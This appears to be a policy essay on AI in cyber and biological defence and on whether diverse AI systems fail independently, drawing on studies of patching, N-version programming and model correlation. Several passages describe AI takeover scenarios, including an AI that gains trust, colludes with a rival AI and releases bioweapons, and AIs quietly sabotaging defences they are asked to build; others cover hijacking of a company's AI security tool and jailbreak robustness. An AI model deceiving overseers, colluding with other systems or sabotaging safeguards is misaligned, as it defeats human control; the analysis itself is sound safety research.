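Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each flaw that remains. With *n* flaws left, the chance that the attacker finds at least one is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

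| Flaws the developer has fixed | Chance that the attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 90 | 40% |
| 99 | 5% |

Fixing the first half of the flaws achieves very little, and most of the benefit comes near the end. A better tool for finding flaws may therefore favour attackers until repairs are complete, even if defenders have the same tool. Real programs also gain new flaws as developers add code, so defenders have to fix flaws faster than developers create them.

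*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) argues that developers will eventually use AI to find flaws in all their code before releasing it, leaving attackers little to find. Buterin expects flaws to persist where programmers struggle to specify what they want, and in software that matters little for security. Part of his evidence is a trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from a survey that an AI tool compiled. That is weak support for a long-range forecast. His reasoning about developers checking code before release is better, but it concerns new software, and hospitals and power stations may run the same programs for decades.

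### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, tested how much of the repair work AI could do by itself. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. They found 54 of these flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for real flaws. The average task cost about $152.

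In the competition, the systems patched about four fifths of the planted flaws they found, a far higher share than defenders have managed elsewhere. Automatic tests checked whether a patch worked, so the teams did not have to persuade a busy volunteer to read it, check that it broke nothing else and release a new version.

After Project Glasswing's first month, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws were of high or critical severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey, but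 outsiders cannot check this.

Outsiders can check some of the open-source work because Anthropic publishes a ledger of its findings. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, compared two versions of the ledger.

| | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
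| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In eight weeks Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. More than 1,600 findings had turned out to be duplicates. VulnCheck suggests that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. An attacker may also find it first.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, accepts part of this criticism but notes that the ledger omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products. The ledger also seems to be behind on fixes. VulnCheck itself traced 442 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about twice the 217 that the company had marked as fixed, and such entries often appear only once a patch exists. The figure of 217 is therefore poor evidence of how much Glasswing has repaired, but progress in open-source software has indeed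 been slow.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and concluded that the danger was overstated. That may be right, but the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before anyone could use them. It therefore doesn't show whether the programme prevented attacks or found flaws that attackers would have ignored.

Human checking causes much of the delay. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months and reviewed only about 6,000. Its new service, OSS Scanner, saves time by sending unreviewed reports directly to projects that ask for them, leaving their maintainers to do the checking. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program found in billions of devices, had published 34 such reports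 by November. They had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet assessed nine. Experts have examined curl for years, so the service may be more useful to other projects. But Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that already keep up with serious reports, and acknowledges that many do not.

AI can write both reports and patches, but somebody still has to check that the patches are safe. The Hacker News cites a study by the security company Veracode in which AI-generated code introduced a security risk in about 44% of coding tasks. That figure covers code of all kinds, so the rate for patches may be higher or lower.

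### From patch to protection

A patch protects users only after they install it. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 2024 found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of the critical flaws known to be under attack. Attackers typically began exploiting such flaws on a large scale within five days. A patch can increase the danger for people who have not installed it because it reveals where the flaw was, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed.

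These delays limit what early access can achieve. GLM-5.3 arrived about 150 days after Mythos Preview. If a partner found a flaw on the first day and the software's maintainers took the customary 90 days to write a patch, users had 60 days to install it before a comparable open model appeared. At the pace Verizon measured, only about half would have done so. The other half might still be better off than without Glasswing, but mainly because they had a patch to install once they realised the danger.

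Google hopes to speed up fixes by putting pressure on developers. Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, reports that Google's security team will cut its deadline for publishing details of flaws to 30 days in 2028. If attackers would find a flaw with AI anyway, secrecy protects users for less time than it used to, and a shorter deadline does them little harm. But a small open-source project cannot work three times faster just because the deadline is shorter. Unless AI takes over much of the checking by 2028, some details will become public before any patch exists.

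The ordinary versions of Anthropic's models block most security work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), but vetted professionals can apply for looser filters. The Hacker News reports that the filters for the tier meant for purely defensive work blocked 46 of 50 test tasks. The next tier, which allows simulated attacks on systems whose owners have agreed, blocked none, and the model completed 34. A defender who needs to know whether an attack would work may therefore need nearly the full capability, and Anthropic has to rely more on vetting users than on filters.

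### Biology

Attackers and defenders need different things in biology, whereas in software both use much the same tools. A software company can send a patch to a billion machines overnight, but nobody can protect a billion people that quickly. A pathogen also copies itself, so a single successful release could harm people across the world, while defenders have to find and protect everyone at risk. That can be slow. Scientists published the Covid-19 virus's genome in January 2020, Britain became the first Western country to authorise a vaccine that December, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer.

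Making a biological weapon, unlike hacking, requires physical materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill. Governments can control some of these, for instance by requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with plenty of money and several trained scientists, tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 but injured no one. If AI supplied the missing skill, controls on materials would matter more, and so would any gaps in them.

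Defences that work against many diseases avoid some of these problems. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Someone with measles infects roughly 15 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would bring that number below one and the outbreak would die out.

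The factors multiply like this only if everyone has all three protections. Suppose each protection independently covered half of the situations in which the disease could spread. Spread would then fall by a factor of less than three. That would stop a flu strain whose carriers infect two people each, but each carrier of measles would still infect about five. Rich countries that installed filters in all their best buildings could therefore remain exposed to the worst diseases.

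Still, defenders have one advantage in biology that they lack in software. Attackers who get hold of a model that finds software flaws can use it too, but they have no use for an air filter, so a government can subsidise ventilation without worrying about helping them.

### Defenders who never receive the tools

Early-access programmes begin with organisations that have strong security teams, because those teams can make use of a long list of flaws. Hospitals and small towns often have nobody to read the list. Anthropic admits in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026) that Glasswing has not yet reduced the risk enough and that defenders of critical infrastructure are severely short of resources. It now offers some of them frontier models and on-site engineers, starting with power, water and transport. The United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems, so no single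 company can send engineers to more than a small fraction of them.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows that defence often depends on more than finding flaws. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but the ransomware still disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England, according to the National Audit Office, because machines had not received the patch or ran versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. A better tool for finding flaws would not have helped those hospitals, which needed somebody to install the patch, money to replace old computers and a way to treat patients during the disruption.

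If large companies become harder to break into, criminals may turn to smaller targets, which would then be worse off than before. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects defensive AI to spread as fast as attacks. Buterin's proposal to make owners liable for equipment that an AI takes over could also hurt the organisations least able to secure it. For example, a rural hospital might have to choose between paying insurance premiums and employing nurses.

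Taking the work away from the hospital would be more effective. Software makers can install updates automatically, and governments can require manufacturers to support medical devices for as long as hospitals use them. Small towns can share a security team or rent software that a larger provider maintains. But a provider that serves hundreds of towns is a more attractive target, and its failure would affect all of them at once.

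### When the victim's own AI lets the attacker in

Defensive tools can create new weaknesses. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism's November account of Binance's investigation describes months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

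The Binance case does not show that defensive AI does more harm than good. North Korean hackers had stolen billions from exchanges by older means, and a company that avoided AI could still be targeted through sham job interviews. But the danger applies to security tools in particular, whatever Binance used its tool for. An AI that looks for intruders has to read logs, messages and code across the company, and if it also repairs what it finds, it needs permission to change things. Whoever gains control of it gets all that access. Something similar happened in 2020, before AI agents existed, when Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-monitoring software and about 18,000 customers installed it.

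A company can limit the damage by giving the AI access only to what each task requires and having a person approve anything irreversible, such as a large transfer. But if a person must approve every repair, the company is safer from a hijacked tool but still has a queue of unrepaired flaws, as the Glasswing figures show. It makes sense to automate repairs that are easy to undo and keep people in charge of the rest.

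### Could defenders' AIs check a stronger one?

So far the attackers have been people or models roughly as capable as the defenders' own. Defence is hardest against a hostile AI that is more capable than anything the defenders have. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes such a conflict. In one of its two endings, a leading American company wrongly believes that its AI is trustworthy. The AI gains the government's trust, joins forces with a rival Chinese AI, and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

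Buterin objects that in the scenario the leading AI acquires almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences stay much as they are, even though medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He does not dispute how fast AI might improve. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters. Similarly, defenders' AIs could remove software flaws before attackers exploit them. He would protect people from persuasion by giving them an AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. Such defences might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position even if they created only a good chance that its attack would partly fail.

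Buterin names three conditions for this to work. Local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control must run physical security. The AI must not be able to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking. And it must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers that in the scenario nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there is no friendly second-strongest AI to defend against the strongest. Kokotajlo also thinks a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger one could think of a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their preparations. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but expects that making an AI trustworthy would put a company more than three months behind.

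In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, the researcher Abram Demski argued that if all the best AIs belong to one hostile coalition, people will have to ask those AIs to build the defences. The AIs could then quietly do a poor job on whichever defence would have stopped them. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that defences would arrive in time even without sabotage, and asked where people could find an AI to talk them out of the delusions that chatbots had encouraged.

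Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, partly defended Buterin. He argued that a takeover that depends on factories and robots would take years to prepare, so a six-month lag need not be decisive. Sabotage might also leave traces. For example, a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, have human experts draw up their own list, and become suspicious if the AI had missed an excellent idea. Kokotajlo replied that the omission would look like an ordinary difference of opinion. But when Lukas Finnveden argued that a company whose whole staff distrusted the AI would have much more influence over it, Kokotajlo agreed that this would be different.

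Measurements from 2026 do not settle the matter. Open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly four to seven months in hacking, which is close to the lag that Kokotajlo considers too long. The same lag also leaves a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. AISI estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model six months behind can complete tasks about 40% as long as the leading model can. If progress were twice as fast, the figure would be about 17%. Buterin's argument is therefore more convincing for slow progress than for the rapid self-improvement that *AI 2027* describes, and he admits that it gets stronger the longer superintelligence takes to arrive.

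Despite this dispute, Buterin and Kokotajlo both worry about a single dominant AI, and both think that treating open-source AI as simply bad is becoming riskier. Buterin still favours slowing superintelligence down, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and Kokotajlo wants international coordination over its development. They disagree about where most of the protection should come from. Buterin would rather make everyone harder to harm than hunt for dangerous actors. Kokotajlo replies that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since nobody can wear body armour all the time, and that the most powerful AI at any moment has to be trustworthy.

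If Kokotajlo is right, a second-strongest AI is useful only if it is trustworthy when the strongest is not. Demski doubts that competition alone would ensure this, because even hundreds of leading companies would train their models with similar methods and data.

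## Diversity of AI development, and whether different systems fail independently

Demski's doubt matters beyond takeover scenarios, because the case for permitting many AI systems rests partly on the hope that a flaw in one won't appear in the others. Whether that hope is justified depends on how the systems differ.

### What can differ

Suppose three hospitals buy software that reads X-rays, each from a different company. If all three companies started from the same open-weight model, the hospitals share one design even though they have different suppliers. If the companies designed their models separately but trained them on the same public collection of X-rays, all three models may miss a disease that the collection leaves out.

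Companies can also differ in their safety methods. One might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, another might have a second model screen the answers, and a third might sell only to customers it has vetted. A trick that defeats one method may not defeat the others.

Patients benefit most from diversity of failures, meaning that when one system makes a mistake, the others usually get the same case right. Different developers, designs and safety methods make this more likely but don't guarantee it. Ecosystem diversity, the degree to which the systems in use differ in ways that matter, therefore depends mainly on how they fail. A market with a dozen companies can still be a monoculture, in which many users depend on the same or very similar systems.

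Using models from different developers is enough to protect against some kinds of failure. When the American government's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026, a security firm that also had access to OpenAI's models could keep working. The same applies if one company goes bankrupt or loses power at its data centre. These problems don't depend on what the models have learned, so it doesn't matter how similar the models are. Similarity does matter a great deal for correlated failure, in which several systems fail on the same occasion or for the same reason.

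### Why permit many kinds of AI

The most familiar argument for diversity is that it works as insurance. A farmer who plants several varieties of potato will probably save some of the crop from a disease that could destroy all of it if he had planted only one. In the same way, a country whose banks, hospitals and power companies use different AI systems might survive a flaw in any one of them.

Another argument for diversity is that nobody knows which safety method will work on much more capable AI, so it may be wise to try several. If there are five methods, each with a 20% chance of working, a government that allows only one has a 20% chance of picking one that works. If it allows all five and their chances are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one works. This is a strong objection to purity requirements, which rely on a single standard. But the chances may not be independent.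 If all five methods depend on researchers being able to identify a model's goals, and that turns out to be impossible, all five will fail.

Diversity may also keep power from becoming concentrated. The technologist Ramez Naam contrasts a "Singleton" future, in which one AI or its owner dominates, with a "Plural" one, in which power remains divided among many. Keeping power divided requires different owners, who can compete with one another and refuse one another's demands. Whether their systems make the same mistakes in reading X-rays matters much less. Restrictions that leave only a few licensed companies in the market make power more concentrated. But separate ownership stops being a check on power if the systems no longer obey their owners, and then Demski's worry about similar training applies again.

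### How correlation limits the insurance

Suppose that *N* systems each estimate some quantity, such as the value of a company, and somebody averages their answers. Each system's error has variance σ², a measure of how widely its errors scatter, and the errors of any two systems have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one system's error says nothing about another's, and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of *N* variances of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by *N*, and therefore its variance by *N*²:

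[*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Adding systems shrinks the first term on the right but leaves the second unchanged. With ten systems and independent errors, the variance falls to 0.1σ². With a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.55σ², and adding more systems cannot bring it below 0.5σ².

| Number of systems | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² |
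| 3 | 0.33σ² | 0.40σ² | 0.67σ² |
| 10 | 0.10σ² | 0.19σ² | 0.55σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.001σ² | 0.10σ² | 0.50σ² |

The formula leaves out errors that every system always makes. If all ten systems always overvalue technology companies by 20%, their average valuation is also 20% too high.

Correlation does even more damage when safety depends on several layers not all failing together. Suppose a company protects a dangerous model with three safeguards, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a common cause, such as a phrasing that none of them detects. Then 1% of attacks defeat all three for that reason. Each safeguard misses about 9% of the remaining attacks, and if those failures are independent, about another 0.07% of attacks get through. Each safeguard still misses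 10% of attacks overall, but about 1.1% now get past all three, roughly eleven times as many as before.

A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help. It would cut the chance that all the safeguards fail together from 1.07% to 1.01%. If the failures were independent, it would cut that chance from 0.1% to 0.01%. The company would do better to look for the common cause of the failures.

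### Programs written separately

Software engineers have faced this problem before. In the 1970s and 1980s, some proposed having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each answer. This method, called N-version programming, works very well if the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives the full results of a 1984 experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, each working alone, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs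 failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so that their individual failure rates would imply if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two of those cases.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, several students overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line when checking whether they did. The shared faults involved students from both universities, and the most experienced programmer made several of them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately get the same parts wrong. They had studied only one programming task and did not conclude that voting is useless, but they advised against relying on it where lives were at stake until more evidence was available. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in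 *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of students. It used 23 models, five coding agents and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometry mistake, calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them, which can be much smaller. Programs written by different agents and in different languages often failed on exactly the same cases.

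Voting still helped. Single programs failed on an average of 387 cases, and groups of three that decided by majority failed on an average of 131. One very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and the other two programs in a group could usually outvote it. But a majority vote fails when two of the three programs make the same mistake, so the share with no failures rose only from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups.

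None of the programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, failed. A buyer who had known this in advance would have done better to use Codex alone than to combine it with others. But all 48 programs had passed the same entry test, so a buyer could not have told them apart, and combining several would have been worthwhile as insurance against choosing a faulty one.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, had similar results. It tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. The researchers discarded programs that failed some basic checks, and the rest had an average reliability of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. Voting in groups of five raised this to 0.91, achieving 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. Groups from a single model achieved only 24% of the possible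 gain, and asking the same model to be more creative made almost no difference.

Yet the single-model groups were more reliable, scoring 0.94 against 0.91 for mixed groups, probably because strong models wrote more of the programs that passed the checks, so more of the single-model groups consisted of their programs. The quality of the systems can therefore matter more than their variety.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest numbers a problem allowed. This weakens the insurance argument, because people need insurance most in unusual situations.

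### Whether better models fail more alike

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) argues that the leading models are becoming more alike, which would shrink the protection that diversity offers as AI improves. The researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions, and averaged each model's five answers to each scenario. A sensible trader buys when the price is below the true value, so they removed the part of each model's behaviour that this gap explained, then measured how strongly the rest was correlated between each pair of models.

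Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders, on both general measures of ability the researchers used. Coming from the same company had no statistically significant effect. However many models were averaged, a variance of at least 0.010 would remain, compared with 0.021 for a single model, so the correlation was close to the 0.5 in the example above. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from more companies does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

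That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model belongs to six of them, so the pairs are not 21 separate pieces of evidence. Judging by the list of models, only three pairs consisted of models from the same company, and with so few pairs the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The remainders are also not necessarily mistakes, since two models that both react to a falling price may both be right to do so.

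The second part of the work simulated a market over 100 rounds. AI traders, all using one kind of model, traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random, while the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the information was accurate, a larger share of AI traders kept the price closer to the true value. The models' similar behavior helped in this case because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

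The researchers then added eight comments to every round, all claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error was now five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

The simulation shows that shared misinformation can turn a stabilising influence into a destabilising one. Each market contained only one kind of model, so the simulation didn't test whether a mixture would have done better. In their mathematical model, Ross and colleagues separate errors caused by a model family's training from errors caused by surroundings all traders share. Mixing families helps only with errors from training. Human traders who all read the same false report can also panic together, so some of this risk has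 little to do with AI.

Other studies differ on whether models' failures become more alike as the models become more capable. According to Ross and colleagues, a 2025 study by Elliot Kim and others compared more than 350 models and found roughly 60% agreement on wrong answers, and Shashwat Goel and others found that such agreement increases with capability. But in the programming experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, the stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. The weaker models tended to make the same simple mistakes, which the stronger ones avoided. The trend may therefore depend on the task. In all these experiments, failures overlapped more than chance would predict.

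Distillation, or training on another model's answers, is one way models become alike. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measured how many different attacks were needed to get harmful answers from every model in a group. For eight models from five providers, the average was 5.4. After all eight had trained on answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, the average fell to 4.1, and the group's robustness fell by 31% on the most affected measure. In a group of six, further training on answers from Claude Opus 4.6 cut the number of attacks from 3.1 to 1.7.

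In a group of ten small models, robustness to separate attacks fell by about 5% while the group's shared robustness fell by 15%, so testing the models one at a time would have revealed much less of the decline. Copying makes it cheaper for new companies to catch up, so it can increase the diversity of developers while making their systems' failures more alike.

### Whether monoculture is as bad as critics say

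Much of the debate about monoculture concerns hiring. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman worry that if every employer uses the same algorithm, a person it rates badly may be unable to find work anywhere. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that employers can also harm themselves. Even if each employer rationally chooses the most accurate algorithm available, together they may hire worse people than if each had used its own.

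Raghavan has since co-written the fullest defence of monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that the choice of algorithm does not change the number of jobs. Once one firm hires the top-ranked candidate, the next has to hire somebody else, even if it uses the same ranking. If three candidates are ranked at random by two firms with one job each, any given candidate has a one in three chance of ending up without a job, whether the firms share a ranking (two of the six possible cases) or rank separately (12 of 36).

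A shared algorithm might still exclude a whole group of people, for example if it were extremely biased against them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms can also exclude a group, even if none of them ranks its members last, and that discrimination is easier to find in one algorithm than in the interaction of many. They find it a stronger objection that separate algorithms together use more information. But a single system can combine those algorithms, for instance by averaging their scores. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, such a combined system picked the best people, separate algorithms did nearly as well, and an ordinary single algorithm did worst.

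Creel has a partial answer on exclusion. When software screens applications before a person reads them, a shared algorithm may keep some applicants from reaching a human reader at any firm. Creel argues that these people could reasonably reject the system if a cheap alternative existed, such as choosing some applications at random. Hedden and Raghavan answer that having an application read is of little use to someone who doesn't get the job. They also admit that combining many algorithms may be impractical, because someone would have to collect all the information each one uses.

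The argument about jobs does not carry over to safety, because a software failure at one hospital doesn't prevent a failure at the next. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that other fields, such as medicine, have a different structure, and leave them for later work.

Suppose ten hospitals each have an AI system that fails on one day in a hundred. Over a year, the total number of failures will be about the same whether they all run one system or ten independent ones. But with one system, all ten hospitals fail together every hundred days or so, and with ten independent systems that would practically never happen. If each breakdown does the same harm regardless of the others, monoculture makes no difference to the expected harm. It is worse if a simultaneous breakdown does more than ten times the harm of a single one, as it might if patients had nowhere else to go. (Where a single failure anywhere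 would be catastrophic, the comparison reverses, because independent systems produce more days with at least one failure.)

Combining many algorithms into one system may improve accuracy by drawing on their diversity, but it also creates risks that hiring simulations don't model. An attacker who breaks into the system can reach everyone who uses it, and whoever runs it has a great deal of power. Separately run systems would limit both risks.

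Sometimes better data would help at least as much as additional models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when models trained on the same data will all be wrong about the same person. If the cause is chance in the training process, training again can help. If the data contain no examples of people like that person, every model may fail, however many there are.

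Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare condition, and a model misses it unless its training records include at least one case. A set of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing none. If five hospitals train separate models on the same 1,000 records, there is a 37% chance that all five models miss the condition. If each hospital collects its own 1,000 records, that chance falls to 0.7%. But if the hospitals pool those 5,000 records to train one shared model, it also has only a 0.7% chance of missing the condition, while each separate model has a 37% chance. In this case the benefit comes from the extra data, and the hospitals would do better to share it than to keep five models.

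### Diversity over time

Over time, pooling information can lead people to explore too little, which Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. In their model, 1,000 people choose one after another between two options, and each picks whichever has done better so far. If the better option does badly early on by chance, everyone may abandon it for good. If people are split into groups that don't see one another's results, some groups are likely to persist with the better option. Over a long enough period, the groups' combined evidence is more likely to identify the better option than if everyone had shared information from the start.

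Safety research could go wrong in the same way if a promising method did badly in its first tests and every laboratory then dropped it. But the benefit in the model depends on somebody eventually seeing all the groups' results, so companies that kept their safety research secret would lose much of that benefit. A single organisation can also explore deliberately, as Google does when it shows some users search results that it doesn't yet rate highly.

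The search argument supports diversity in research more than diversity in products, because laboratories can compare safety methods without selling every system they test. A government could limit what companies release and still fund several kinds of safety research, although researchers may be able to test some methods properly only on the most capable models.

Diversity may also matter because models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote. When models train repeatedly on such text, they gradually get worse, because errors accumulate and rarer knowledge disappears. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of text among one, two, four or sixteen small models. In each of ten rounds, the models produced new text, which the researchers shuffled together and divided equally among them for training.

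A single model had the best average performance only over the first two or three rounds. Over all ten, groups of four did best. Groups of sixteen started badly, because each model had so little text to learn from, but improved later. Larger models deteriorated faster on their own, which made diversity more valuable. Diversity still helped when human writing replaced a tenth of the generated text in every round.

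These models had about 125 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size, and commercial developers select their training data much more carefully. The models in a group also differed only in the text they learned from. One company could create that kind of diversity by itself, so the experiment supports variety among models but doesn't show that many companies have to build them.

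### What a regulator could measure or require

A regulator could begin by asking where each system comes from. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists six ways two AI systems can share an origin or a blind spot. They may have the same training data, base model or teacher, training procedure, surrounding tools, way of checking results, or standard to check against. Buying from another vendor ensures a different training procedure and perhaps a different base model, but does little about the rest. Ross and colleagues likewise suggest governments might require companies to disclose the provenance of their models. Companies treat much of this information as secret, so a confidential register may be more realistic than publication.

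Shared origins suggest that systems will fail together, but only testing them on the same cases can show whether they do. Ghanem proposes a ratio for measuring this when one AI checks another's work. Suppose an AI programmer makes a certain kind of mistake in 10% of its programs, and an AI reviewer misses 10% of such mistakes when testers plant them. If the two fail independently, 1% of programs will go out with the mistake. But if the reviewer misses 40% of the mistakes this programmer makes, 4% will, and the ratio of 4% to 1% is four. A ratio of one indicates independence. Testers would have to repeat the test whenever either model changed.

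Ross and colleagues want regulators to audit populations of models, much as financial regulators watch for risks that many banks share. A body like AISI, which already tests many models on the same tasks, could calculate how much their failures overlap with little extra work. It could also measure how many different attacks it takes to defeat all the leading models, which would show whether copying was making them vulnerable to the same attacks.

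None of this would establish that very rare disasters are independent. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, argues that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where software has to be extremely reliable. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 uses and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in 100 million uses. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300 million trials without a joint failure. They could detect a strong correlation much sooner, so tests are better at revealing correlated failures than at ruling them out.

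For critical services, a regulator could require a backup that works on different principles. In software, the backup could be a program that applies fixed rules, or a mathematical proof that code meets its specification. Ghanem notes that these do not share a language model's blind spots for the faults they cover, though they cannot show whether the specification itself is right. A hospital could keep a radiologist on call. The radiologist would have to look at the X-ray before seeing the AI's answer, since people who see the answer first tend to adopt its mistakes.

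Regulators could also require systems to stop safely when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled wing flaps on the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew followed backup procedures. On a Swedish railway, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed. This method works without anyone knowing which program is right, but it fails if both make the same mistake, and it only suits machines that have a safe state to return to.

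The most direct measure would be to limit how many users may depend on one model. Hedden and Raghavan report that Creel and Hellman have suggested making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring or lending across a whole sector. Buyers are unlikely to diversify enough without regulation, because each gains from using the best model while the risk of a simultaneous failure falls on everyone. But a limit on market share would guarantee only that the suppliers differ, not that their systems fail independently. Some hospitals could have to switch to a worse system that had learned the same mistakes from the same teacher model, so a regulator would need to measure how the systems fail before telling anyone to switch.

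## The objection that diversity multiplies risks

When hospitals use several different AI systems, a single flaw is less likely to stop all the hospitals at once. But some catastrophes could result from one failure. If one misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, or one model could help a sect release an engineered plague, it would not matter that every other developer's models were safe. On this view, each developer that a government permits adds another chance of catastrophe, so diversity makes the world more dangerous.

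### When one failure is enough

Suppose each developer has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and developers fail independently. One developer gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is what remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, the annual chance of catastrophe is 9.6% with ten developers and 39.5% with fifty. Over ten years, the chance with ten developers is 63%. To return the annual chance to 1%, each of the ten would have to be about ten times as safe as a single developer, and each of the fifty about fifty times as safe.

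When a single developer's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk is higher if developers fail independently than if they fail together. If three developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 27% if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together. Independence does reduce risk in layered defences, where an attack has to defeat every safeguard.

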